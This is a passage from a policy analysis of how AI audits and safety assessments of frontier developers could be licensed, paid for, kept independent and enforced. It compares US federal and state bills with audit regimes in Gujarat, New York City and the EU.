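The fourth is very strict, because an assessor that did careful work but missed something would still lose its licence. To keep it, the assessor would have to show that it had identified the failure in a report and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's inaction was to blame.

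This gives assessors a reason to be frank, since they can no longer lose the licence over a problem they have put in writing. It also encourages them to put everything in writing. A report on Larkmoor with 90 recommendations would protect the assessor better than a report with six, but Larkmoor's engineers might overlook the recommendation that mattered.

The penalty may also be too severe to use. If only three bodies held licences and one lost its licence, its clients would need the other two to take them on. An Under Secretary might avoid making the finding for that reason. The bill lets the rules set out circumstances that call for corrective action instead of loss of the licence, which could reduce this risk.

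The government would at least be able to see how assessors work. Assessors must keep their supporting materials for five years and hand them over on request, and the Under Secretary could order a further assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. Section 10 gives Illinois officials neither of these powers over auditors.

#### Subcontractors

An IVO may give parts of an assessment to specialist organizations. For example, an accounting firm could hold the licence, check Larkmoor's records itself and hire a biology laboratory to judge the filter. The firm would remain responsible for the whole assessment and sign the report. The laboratory would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality.

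This clause is a sensible response to the shortage, because neither the accountants nor the biologists could easily do the whole job alone. It would also let small specialists enter the market without setting up the administration that a licence requires. However, the firm that signs the report may not understand the most important part of it.

#### When the duty would start

A very large developer would have to retain an assessor one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement", or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as very large, if that is later. If the next Congress enacted the same text on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due on 28 August 2027. If the first licence followed on 1 March 2028, developers that already qualified would need an assessor by 1 March 2029, two years after enactment.

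The bill sets no deadline for the first licence. If nobody qualified, the duty would never begin, and a developer that preferred not to have an assessor would have no reason to help one qualify. But once a single IVO was licensed, the one-year period would begin for every very large developer, even if that IVO could take only one client. The other developers would need more bodies to be licensed within the year.

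The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the market for assessors. It would count the licensed bodies, compare their capacity with demand, look for barriers to entry and assess how independent the bodies are of the industry. On the dates above, its first report would be due on the day of the first licence, when there would be almost no licensed bodies to count.

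### Immunity from suit

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would make an assessor immune, under federal and state law, from all claims for loss connected with a catastrophic risk that has come true in a model it assessed. The only condition is that the assessor held a licence at the time of the assessment.

The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". The bill takes its definition of that phrase from a federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other countermeasures in public health emergencies. Under that definition, the assessor must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowing that it had no legal or factual justification. It must also have disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit.

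The injured person would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and could sue only in federal court. An assessor that acted consistently with its obligations and the Under Secretary's rules and guidance could not, as a matter of law, have committed willful misconduct. The plaintiff could not demand documents until the assessor had had a chance to move to dismiss the case and the court had ruled on any such motion. Since the bill exempts assessment reports from public-records requests, the plaintiff would have to begin with the redacted version on the developer's website.

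Suppose Larkmoor's assessor carelessly skipped the filter test, and an attacker then used the model to make a pathogen that killed 60 people. Their families could not sue the assessor, because carelessness is not willful misconduct. Suppose instead that the model carried out a cyberattack that cost businesses $2 billion and injured nobody. The businesses could not sue the assessor even if it had lied, because the exception does not cover property. In both cases the immunity would protect only the assessor, not Larkmoor. It would also not stop Larkmoor from suing an assessor that leaked its secrets, since that loss has nothing to do with a catastrophe.

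The argument for immunity is that liability could reduce the supply of auditors. An auditor paid $1 million could be held liable for a catastrophe that did $1 billion of damage, a thousand times its fee. A small evaluator could not survive such a judgment and might not be able to get insurance against it. Specialists with reputations and savings to lose might then stop doing audits, leaving the work to firms without a reputation or savings at stake.

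That argument supports some protection, but hardly this much. A cap on damages, or immunity for assessors who took reasonable care, would also make the risk insurable, and families could still recover something from an assessor that never ran the test. The trade groups that opposed AB 1405 wanted auditors to face "reputational and legal consequences for their misconduct, negligence". The bill removes the legal consequences of negligence in the worst cases and relies on the licence instead. It forbids an IVO from knowingly making a misrepresentation or omission in a report, but the fines in that part of the bill apply to developers, not assessors.

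The bill also leaves unclear whether the biology laboratory in the earlier example would be immune. A subcontractor "shall stand in the place of" the IVO, but the clause passes on the IVO's obligations without mentioning its protections. If the laboratory had no immunity, injured people could sue the small specialist but not the large firm that hired it.

### California's SB 813: approval without a mandate

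SB 813 also uses the term "independent verification organization", but for something much weaker. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write the application requirements, the criteria for approval, and the procedures for suspending or ending approval.

An applicant will submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. Under the final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, the agency must at least consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical expertise on its staff, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free of control by the company it assesses. An approved body must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes to its funding that bear on its independence.

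The agency must be able to consider an approved body's cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend it. The federal bill's six grounds for revocation do not mention such lapses by name, but they should, because a spy might find it easier to steal a developer's secrets from its auditor than from the developer.

Under an earlier, far more ambitious version of California's SB 813, the attorney general would have approved private regulators for three years at a time. The regulators would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from models that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

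By June 2026 the sponsor had replaced this with a seven-member state commission that would write two sets of standards, one for compliance with the law and a higher one for safety. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge audit methods in every field that uses AI. The final law has no commission, certified models or presumption of care. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome.

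Because California's scheme is voluntary, demand for approval will have to come from customers, insurers, courts or the laws of other states. A California approval would be good evidence of "demonstrated competence" in Illinois, for example, though the Illinois Act gives it no special weight. But the Illinois audit duty begins on the day California's criteria are due, so the first Illinois auditors will probably have to work without California approval.

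The law's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers know how the models work, and competitors may monitor each other. But the engineers will also advise on who is fit to assess their employers, and rival companies may share an interest in lenient assessors.

The main benefit is that California can test its criteria before anything important depends on them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that she expects the system to move toward "more required or expected audits". She added that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations. SB 813 requires the agency to consider existing standards and gather views on them, but it no longer requires anyone to write the missing ones.

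The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license and discipline IVOs. Each IVO would check both compliance and adequacy, jobs that the FRONTIER Act splits. In California, companion bills on chatbot safety, AB 2023 and SB 1119, would have the attorney general write professional standards for auditors. Both bills were still moving through the legislature in July 2026.

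Anthropic wants a similar system at the federal level. In June 2026 it called for published standards and possibly a licence for evaluators, along with public support for new evaluation groups. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI would also prefer a federal requirement to a state one but called California's laws a step in the right direction.

### Accreditation and oversight boards

Accreditation bodies assess auditing firms. In the United States, for example, the ANSI National Accreditation Board examines firms that certify other companies against international standards. It reads a firm's procedures, visits its offices, watches its auditors at work and returns periodically.

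AI already has a version of this. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets out how a company should manage AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities and a process for assessing risk. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. In January 2025, Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, a firm that the American board had accredited.

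The procedure is familiar to large companies, works across borders and needs no new law. A legislature could also require auditors to hold the accreditation. But ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI in any organization, including one that only uses a chatbot to answer customers. A certifier could confirm that Larkmoor has a process for testing its models, assigns people to it and reviews it, but would have no standard for deciding whether 60 percent was the right threshold on a biology test. Accreditation is therefore useful evidence that a firm can carry out an orderly audit, but weak evidence that it understands catastrophic risk.

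Accountants follow separate rules. In the United States, the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) govern how they gather evidence and express a conclusion about something other than financial statements. Under these standards, an accountant may accept the work only if the criteria are suitable, which includes being objective and reasonably measurable. Larkmoor's checkable clause would meet this requirement, but an accountant might well refuse to give an opinion on whether the company had run "appropriate evaluations". That would put pressure on developers to write better plans.

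California has built these standards into its second auditor law. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An auditor Larkmoor voluntarily hired to check its controls under SB 53 would probably have to register.

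Registered auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, state what they could not examine, and avoid auditing their own work. They may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. They may not assign anyone who worked for the client in the past 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Last year's head of evaluation at Larkmoor could therefore audit a rival but not Larkmoor. An earlier version of the law also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final version lets them start as soon as the audit ends.

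Licensed accountants who follow the AICPA's standards automatically satisfy the rules on reports and independence. The accounting firms Didech had in mind can therefore enter the field more easily than small technical groups, which have to learn a new set of rules.

To register, an auditor lists her qualifications, describes her methods and pays a fee, but the agency does not test her competence. It publishes her submission with a statement that the state does not endorse her. The law requires each audit team to have the necessary skills among its members, but the agency would normally learn that a team lacked them only after someone complained. It can then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Complaints about accountants go to the state board that licenses them.

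The agency estimated that an earlier, somewhat different version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), a legislative cost analysis. The final law allows fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors registered and split that estimated cost equally, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a ten-person evaluation group might not.

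#### Inspecting finished audits

An oversight board goes further by reviewing completed audits. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to oversee the auditors of American public companies. The board registers audit firms, sets standards and disciplines firms that break them. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and others at least once every three years, and reads the files from a selection of their audits.

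An inspector could have caught an auditor who read Larkmoor's nine test reports but never opened the gateway log. A licence application or accreditation visit would not reliably catch this, because both focus on what the firm can do rather than what it did for this client. However, the inspector would need the auditor's working papers, which an Illinois developer may prevent her from taking away. Inspection would also give another outsider access to the developer's secrets.

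A dozen audits a year would not keep a board of this kind busy, and its inspectors would have no settled standards to apply because the field has not yet agreed on any. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose are a start, but they grade the depth of an audit, not the auditor's competence. For the next few years, a small inspection team inside an existing agency would make more sense than a separate board.

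### Government testers

A government can also do the auditing itself. Two government institutes, CAISI (called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025) and the UK AI Security Institute, already test frontier models. Developers give them early access under voluntary agreements, and institute staff test the models for dangerous abilities and send the developers their findings. In 2024, for example, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it.

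Government testers have no client to please and can work with classified information. A government laboratory can check whether a model gives accurate help with a nuclear weapon, which a private evaluator cannot easily do. The state also vets its own employees, so no separate certifier is necessary.

But these institutes evaluate models. To replace Larkmoor's auditor, they would have to read approval forms, interview engineers and search for models missing from the company's list. They would need different staff and a legal right of entry to do this. Their access currently depends on the developer's consent, and their priorities depend on the government of the day. Both institutes were renamed in 2025 to remove the word "Safety". They would also have to compete with developers' salaries to hire staff.

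Several proposals would make testing before release compulsory. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing an advanced AI system. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a system like the one for aircraft. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he wants compulsory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

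Amodei would leave the testing to "a qualified third party", which again raises the question of who decides that the tester is qualified. The senators' bill avoids that question by giving the programme to a federal department. But the department would depend on its own tests, and a company with a model ready for sale would press it to finish quickly. Under either plan, somebody outside the testing body should be able to repeat the tests, as the FRONTIER Act's further assessments would allow.

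AB 1's resident evaluators fall somewhere between a licence and a government inspectorate. The bill summary from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office lists no qualifications for them. According to Mowshowitz, the bill also has a section on a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center. If the state assigns the evaluators, it will have to judge their competence itself, whether it hires them or chooses among private groups. The criteria that California must write for SB 813 by January 2028 would be an obvious place to start, provided they are strict enough for someone based in a developer's offices.

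## Who chooses and pays the auditor: evidence from other industries

Even a competent auditor may be lenient with a client. Larkmoor chose its auditor, pays her fee, and can hire someone else next year if it dislikes her report on coding-b, the model that hundreds of employees used before its test was finished.

Suppose an auditor's firm makes a profit of $200,000 on an audit, and she expects it to earn another $1 million from the client's next five. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, honesty costs the firm $400,000 on average. She could avoid that cost without lying by deciding, perhaps sincerely, that one late test in ten was not a "material" deviation. There are also only about a dozen possible clients, and their lawyers and safety staff probably know each other, so a reputation for harshness could lose her firm several of them.

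### What the conflict rules cover

The Illinois General Assembly's audit clause bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making any payment, or its amount, depend on the audit's results. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, repeats both prohibitions for its yearly compliance audits. For the licensed assessors of very large developers, the bill leaves the conflict rules to regulation. The assessor's lead partner would have to certify in each report that the assessor had no conflicts under those rules.

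These rules stop an auditor from owning part of Larkmoor or collecting a bonus for a clean report. They do not cover the $400,000 incentive in the example, which comes from the auditor's hope of future work, because Larkmoor never has to promise that work and so no payment depends on the audit's result.

Several other sources of pressure remain in Illinois:

- **Selection.** Larkmoor can interview five firms, ask each how it would treat a new version of a tested model, and hire the most lenient.
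- **Replacement.** It can change auditors every year without giving a reason or telling the state. An American public company, by contrast, must announce within four business days that its auditor has left and disclose recent disagreements between them.
- **Price.** The Act sets no minimum fee. A fee that covers only a quick look at nine test reports will probably buy only that.
- **Staff.** The ban on financial interests applies to the auditor and the developer. If one of the auditor's employees owns Larkmoor shares, the report must disclose the conflict, but the Act does not clearly bar that employee from the audit. Nor does it stop the lead auditor from taking a job at Larkmoor afterwards.
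- **Other business.** Neither Illinois nor the federal bill defines "financial interest", and it is unclear whether the term covers a consulting contract.

The collapse of Enron, an American energy company, shows why it matters whether an auditor sells other services to the company it audits. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. The other work gave the firm a reason to keep Enron's managers happy, even if its audit fee did not depend on the result. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors. Illinois did not adopt either rule for AI audits.

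Large accounting firms already do business with AI developers. In 2024 PwC became OpenAI's largest corporate customer and the first reseller of ChatGPT Enterprise. A reseller makes money when the developer's product sells, so it arguably has a financial interest in the developer. But "financial interest" more often refers to shares or loans, and a court would have to settle the question. Small technical groups rarely have such contracts, though they may need a developer's goodwill to get early access to models for their research.

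The federal bill usefully requires an assessor to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, whereas an Illinois auditor reports only to the developer.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how much difference these pressures make comes from a two-year randomized trial of factories in Gujarat, a state in western India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit. An auditor measured the plant's air and water pollution and sent the readings to the state regulator. The regulator certified the auditors, but the plants chose and paid them.

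The sample was all 473 plants subject to audit in the industrial regions around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them under a new system, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes. The other 240 continued as before.

The new system changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
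2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by a research network that runs such trials, puts the fee at 45,000 rupees, then roughly $1,000. That covered the cost of the measurements and left a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency went back to the plants and repeated 20 percent of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors received a bonus for accurate reporting.

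Under the old system, plants negotiated the price themselves and nobody verified the reports. Some audits were so cheap that the auditors had probably taken no readings.

The researchers also had pollution measured independently at plants in both groups, so they could compare what an auditor reported with what came out of the chimney or drain. J-PAL points out that it is rarely possible to observe directly whether auditors are telling the truth.

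Under the old system, auditors often reported that plants met pollution limits when they did not. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be in compliance.

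The new system cut the rate of false compliance reports by about 80 percent, which would bring it from 29 percent to roughly 6 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants that had not chosen them. So incompetence was not the main cause of the false reports, and certifying the auditors had not prevented them.

The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely pollution varies from plant to plant. Using it lets the researchers average air and water pollutants measured in different units.) Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. That makes sense if the regulator was likely to punish extreme violations but tended to overlook small ones, because a truthful report gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the plant expected the regulator to act on the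 report.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much randomly assigning auditors would achieve without the fixed fee or the repeat readings. The researchers also helped run the system, and an overstretched agency might run it less carefully. Still, the difference in false reports was very large, and it is hard to attribute to other causes because the plants were allocated at random.

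Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* attributes this to the clear findings and the researchers' continuing work with Indian agencies. The researchers also took the evidence to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

### Which parts would work with a dozen developers

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors. Suppose instead that 12 large AI developers each need a yearly audit and four firms can do the audits.

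Random assignment can remove the main incentive to write a lenient report even in a small market. If Larkmoor cannot influence next year's draw, an auditor no longer risks losing $400,000 by writing a harsh report. Each firm would need enough staff for three audits a year, and some pairings would be impossible. For example, a firm that helped Larkmoor design its biology test could not sensibly audit the results. If such conflicts ruled out two of the four firms, the draw would be between the other two.

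A bigger difference is that an AI developer's training methods may be worth billions, whereas a chemical plant in Surat probably had little that its auditor could sell to a competitor. Larkmoor could reasonably object to an audit firm with a poor security record or a team that had just left a rival. A law could let each developer strike one name from the list, with a written reason, before the draw. If developers could strike more names, they would begin to regain their choice of auditor.

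A central pool would be easy to fund. At $1 million each, 12 audits would cost $12 million a year, and Illinois already charges large developers a registration fee. But a flat fee per audit would work poorly, because an auditor would lose money by searching harder. The Gujarat researchers knew what a set of pollution readings cost, but nobody knows in advance how long it will take to search a developer's logs for a model like coding-b. Paying for hours worked, up to a limit, or setting a fee for each level of depth would be better.

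Repeat checks could also work on a small scale, because the Gujarat agency repeated individual readings rather than whole audits. An inspector could recheck two of Larkmoor's ten models, chosen at random, every year. If the auditor had misreported one model, the inspector would have a 20 percent chance of picking it. If she misreported one model every year for five years, the chance of catching her at least once would be 67 percent.

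If an auditor gains $400,000 by being lenient and has a 20 percent chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $2 million for honesty to pay better. Losing her licence and all her clients might cost her that much.

The inspector would also need evidence, which Illinois does not require anyone to keep. A technician can recheck a chimney a week later, but by the time an inspector rechecks an AI audit, the developer may have deleted the logs or trained the model further.

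The accuracy bonus is the hardest part to copy. A second auditor can confirm the date Coding-b's test finished. But two competent biologists may disagree about whether Larkmoor's biology filter is good enough, and a bonus for agreeing with the second would reward the first for guessing her opinion.

The Gujarat results are strong evidence about compliance audits but weaker evidence about adequacy assessments. Assessors face at least as much financial pressure to be lenient as compliance auditors do, but random checks would be much less able to expose a lenient judgement.

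### New York City's bias audits

In New York City, employers have had a say in whether they need an audit. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to software that scores or screens job applicants. An employer that uses such software must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year, and must post a summary of the results and notify applicants.

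The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

The city's independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. They bar anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool from auditing it, along with anyone who has a direct or material indirect financial interest in the employer or the software vendor. The employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

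In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues (2024) asked 155 student investigators to look for the required documents as a job applicant would. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs did not "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, in which case the law would not apply. An outsider cannot tell these employers from those that ignored the law, which is why the study uses the term "null compliance". An employer with a low ratio has a reason to decide that its recruiters make the real decisions, because publishing a ratio of 0.5 could help applicants sue for discrimination, while the penalty for a first violation is at most $500.

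Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*, a study of the same law, and concluded that it had failed to create an effective auditing system. They said the law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, and left auditors, vendors and employers to work this out themselves.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of enforcement by the city department responsible. The department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software did not reach the right place.

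Frontier developers would find it much harder to avoid an audit this way, because there are few of them and computing power and revenue determine who is covered. If Larkmoor published no audit, journalists and rivals would soon notice. But a developer that writes its own plan can still decide what the auditor looks at, as Larkmoor did by leaving its 5,000 automated agents out of its plan. Waiting for complaints would work even less well than in New York, since hardly anyone outside the company would know those agents existed.

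### The EU's audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires company-paid audits in a market roughly comparable in size to frontier AI. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company meets duties such as handling complaints, explaining its recommendation systems, and assessing and reducing risks to society.

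The platform chooses the auditor, but the Act restricts the choice more than Illinois does. The fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may not have sold the platform related consulting in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell it any for 12 months afterwards. No auditor may do these audits for the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must also give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions, whereas Illinois requires access only to "materials".

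Most of the first reports appeared in November 2024. The accounting firm EY audited Google's and Meta's services, and KPMG audited TikTok. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a small specialist firm, audited Wikipedia.

Many of these reports gave a negative overall opinion even though the platforms paid the auditors, so paying the auditor does not always buy a clean report. The Commission's rules partly explain the negative opinions, because a negative conclusion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative. Larkmoor would have failed under that rule because of coding-b, although in Illinois it could still have "substantially complied". The European rule makes it harder to hide a failure in the details, but it also gives a platform with one small fault the same overall result as one with twenty serious faults.

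Critics have focused more on how the auditors reached individual conclusions. Where the Act uses an open term such as "timely", some auditors judged the platform by a definition the platform had supplied. Some also declined to give a conclusion on duties the Commission was already investigating. Lawyers would understand that caution, but an independent opinion would have been most useful on those duties. The Commission had opened proceedings against X, TikTok and Meta before the first audits were finished, so it had not needed the audits to find its first cases.

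While the Act was still a proposal, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021) that a handful of very large platforms could gain influence over the auditors who depended on them for work. EY, for example, also audits the financial statements of Meta and of Google's parent company, Alphabet, so a dispute over a platform audit could put a much larger client relationship at risk. The ban on related consulting does not cover financial audits. These ties do not show that EY softened its conclusions, some of which were negative.

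The negative conclusions show that a paid auditor will sometimes report bad news. But nobody repeated a random sample of the auditors' tests, as the technical agency did in Gujarat, so we can't know how many of the positive conclusions were wrong.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it would change | What it would leave | With about a dozen developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment by lot or by government | The developer could no longer pick a lenient auditor or drop a harsh one | Bargaining over fees; hopes of other work or a job | Workable, but conflicts and security concerns would shrink the list |
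| Pooled fees | The developer could no longer underpay or withhold payment | The developer's choice of auditor, unless somebody else assigns one | Cheap; a flat fee would reward shallow work |
| Rotation | A new auditor would look at old habits | The wish to win renewal until the limit arrives | Each change costs time, and there may be few replacements |
| Repeat checks | Auditors would risk exposure | Disagreement over matters of judgement | Workable if someone keeps the logs and working papers |
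| Auditor liability | Careless or false reports could cost the auditor money | Harm that nobody can trace to the audit | Small firms may be unable to get insurance |

Rotation can keep an auditor from getting too close to its client, but much depends on how often the auditor changes and whether the whole firm is replaced. A ten-year limit like the EU's still gives an auditor nine annual renewals to hope for. Changing firms every year would remove that hope, but each new firm would have to learn where Larkmoor keeps its logs. American financial auditing rules require the lead partner to rotate every five years but let the firm stay. The board that oversees those auditors raised the idea of rotating firms in 2011 and later dropped it.

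A three-year appointment with no renewal would probably suit AI audits better. The auditor would have time to get to know the company and no renewal to win by pleasing it. The state would also have to approve any early dismissal, or the company could end the appointment after the first bad report.

Liability acts too late to be the main remedy. It might make an auditor more careful about a catastrophe, but most lenient findings will never lead to one. If a developer runs a test late and nobody is harmed, nobody has a reason to sue. The FRONTIER Act would weaken this remedy further by giving licensed assessors broad immunity from claims over catastrophes.

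The strongest combination would be to assign auditors to developers, pay them from a pool, and randomly check the evidence. Assignment removes the developer's power to reward leniency, and the checks address auditors who are just lazy. Pooled fees alone would do much less, because developers could still choose which auditors the pool paid.

An official who assigns auditors could choose a harsh one for a company the government dislikes and a gentle one for a company it favours. Drawing auditors at random from a list of qualified firms avoids this. The official would still decide which firms were on the list, but before knowing which developer each would audit.

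### Government assignment in the November 2026 revisions

Representative Lori Trahan took up part of this idea four months after she and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November 2026 she released a section-by-section summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow, according to her press release, carried by Targeted News Service. The revisions would let the government assign evaluators, guarantee evaluators access to developers, and add corrective orders.

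The July text was already stronger on access than the Illinois Act. It entitled compliance auditors and licensed assessors to access to personnel and systems as well as records. Assessors had to describe in their reports any material limit on their access, and the developer's security rules had to be "narrowly tailored". Under that text, an auditor in Larkmoor's position could have insisted on speaking to the engineer who opened access to coding-b.

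Assignment would be a bigger change, because the July text left each developer to retain its own auditor and assessor. It could also help if assessors were scarce. If only two or three were licensed when the duty to retain one began, the richest developers could hire them first, whereas an official could assign them to the developers posing the greatest risk.

Allowing officials to assign auditors is a weaker safeguard than requiring them to. If officials normally let developers choose and step in only after trouble, an auditor still has good reason to please its client in ordinary years. Payment matters too, since a developer that has to accept an assigned auditor could still bargain the fee down until the auditor had time to read only the test reports.

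The evaluators the state would assign under California's AB 1 would work inside the company, which would put them under a pressure that an annual auditor hardly feels. An evaluator who works alongside Larkmoor's engineers for three years may come to trust them too much or hope for a job there. Moving evaluators to another developer every couple of years would help, as would a waiting period before they could join a company they had evaluated.

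## Enforcement after a bad audit, and which government acts

An honest audit report does not force a developer to change anything. In Gujarat, truthful readings seem to have mattered most where plants expected a penalty. Larkmoor's auditor has reported that hundreds of employees used the company's model coding-b for 24 days before the company finished testing it. The consequences depend on what powers officials have.

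A bad audit can lead to publication, a recommendation, a fine, an order to fix the problem or an order to stop, listed from weakest to strongest. The Illinois Act clearly provides for the first three. The auditor must include recommendations in her report, and Larkmoor must publish a redacted version, but section 10 does not require the company to adopt the recommendations. Larkmoor could ignore her advice to make its gateway block untested models, and it would break the law only if it broke its plan again. The FRONTIER Act's July text would add an order to stop, and Representative Lori Trahan's November revisions would add an order to fix.

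### How large the fines are

Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois Act. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Latham & Watkins. New York has the same maximums, and California's maximum is $1 million.

SB 1047 would have let a court fine a developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at market prices for cloud computing, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For the example run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which costs about $153 million at $2 per chip per hour, the maximum fine would have been $15.3 million for a first violation and $45.8 million for a later one.

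Suppose coding-b cost that much to train and the late test is Larkmoor's first violation.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine for the late test |
|---|---|
| Illinois, New York, California | $1 million, if 24 days count as one violation |
| SB 1047 | Nothing, unless the breach caused harm or an imminent threat; then $15.3 million |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | $24 million, because each day counts separately |

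If an Illinois court also counted each day separately, the maximum there would be $70 million: $1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the other 23.

If the court counts the breach as one violation, Larkmoor might profit from it. Suppose coding-b saved an average of 400 employees two hours each per day for 17 working days, and an hour of their time is worth $150. Larkmoor would have gained about $2 million, twice the maximum fine.

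A $3 million fine is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the Illinois audit duty covers, which takes in $500 million a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in about $350 billion in 2024, or $3 million every four and a half minutes. Fines of this size will not deter a rich developer by themselves. A daily fine is more serious if the violation lasts, since $1 million a day adds up to $365 million in a year.

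### The FRONTIER Act's 30-day cycle

The July text, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, sets a timetable for what follows each adequacy assessment of a very large developer. Suppose Larkmoor has become a very large developer, and on 1 October 2029 its licensed assessor reports that the biology filter is too weak and recommends a better one.

| Day | Latest date | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
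| 0 | 1 October | The assessor sends the report to Larkmoor and the Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time |
| 14 | 15 October | Larkmoor tells the assessor in writing what it has done or intends to do |
| 21 | 22 October | The assessor gives Larkmoor a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 30 | 31 October | Larkmoor sends the Under Secretary its plan, the key findings and the assessor's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report |

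The assessor must give an opinion within seven days of receiving Larkmoor's reply, so an early reply brings the opinion forward. The assessor decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months, so the next report is due by 1 April 2030.

The public gets the assessment report but not the opinion on Larkmoor's reply, so a reader could learn that the filter was weak but not whether the company had agreed to replace it. If an attorney general thinks Larkmoor has blacked out too much of the report, the Under Secretary must review the redactions within 30 days, a check that Illinois lacks.

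Models change between reports, so the bill also provides for extra ones. An assessor must report within seven days if they decide that an earlier clean finding no longer holds, a recommended fix would no longer work, or the developer's account of its actions is no longer accurate. The developer and the assessor then have seven days each to respond, and the government must have the developer's answer by day 21. The Under Secretary can also order an assessment at any time, for example after an incident or to check whether the developer made the recommended changes.

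An assessor that decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

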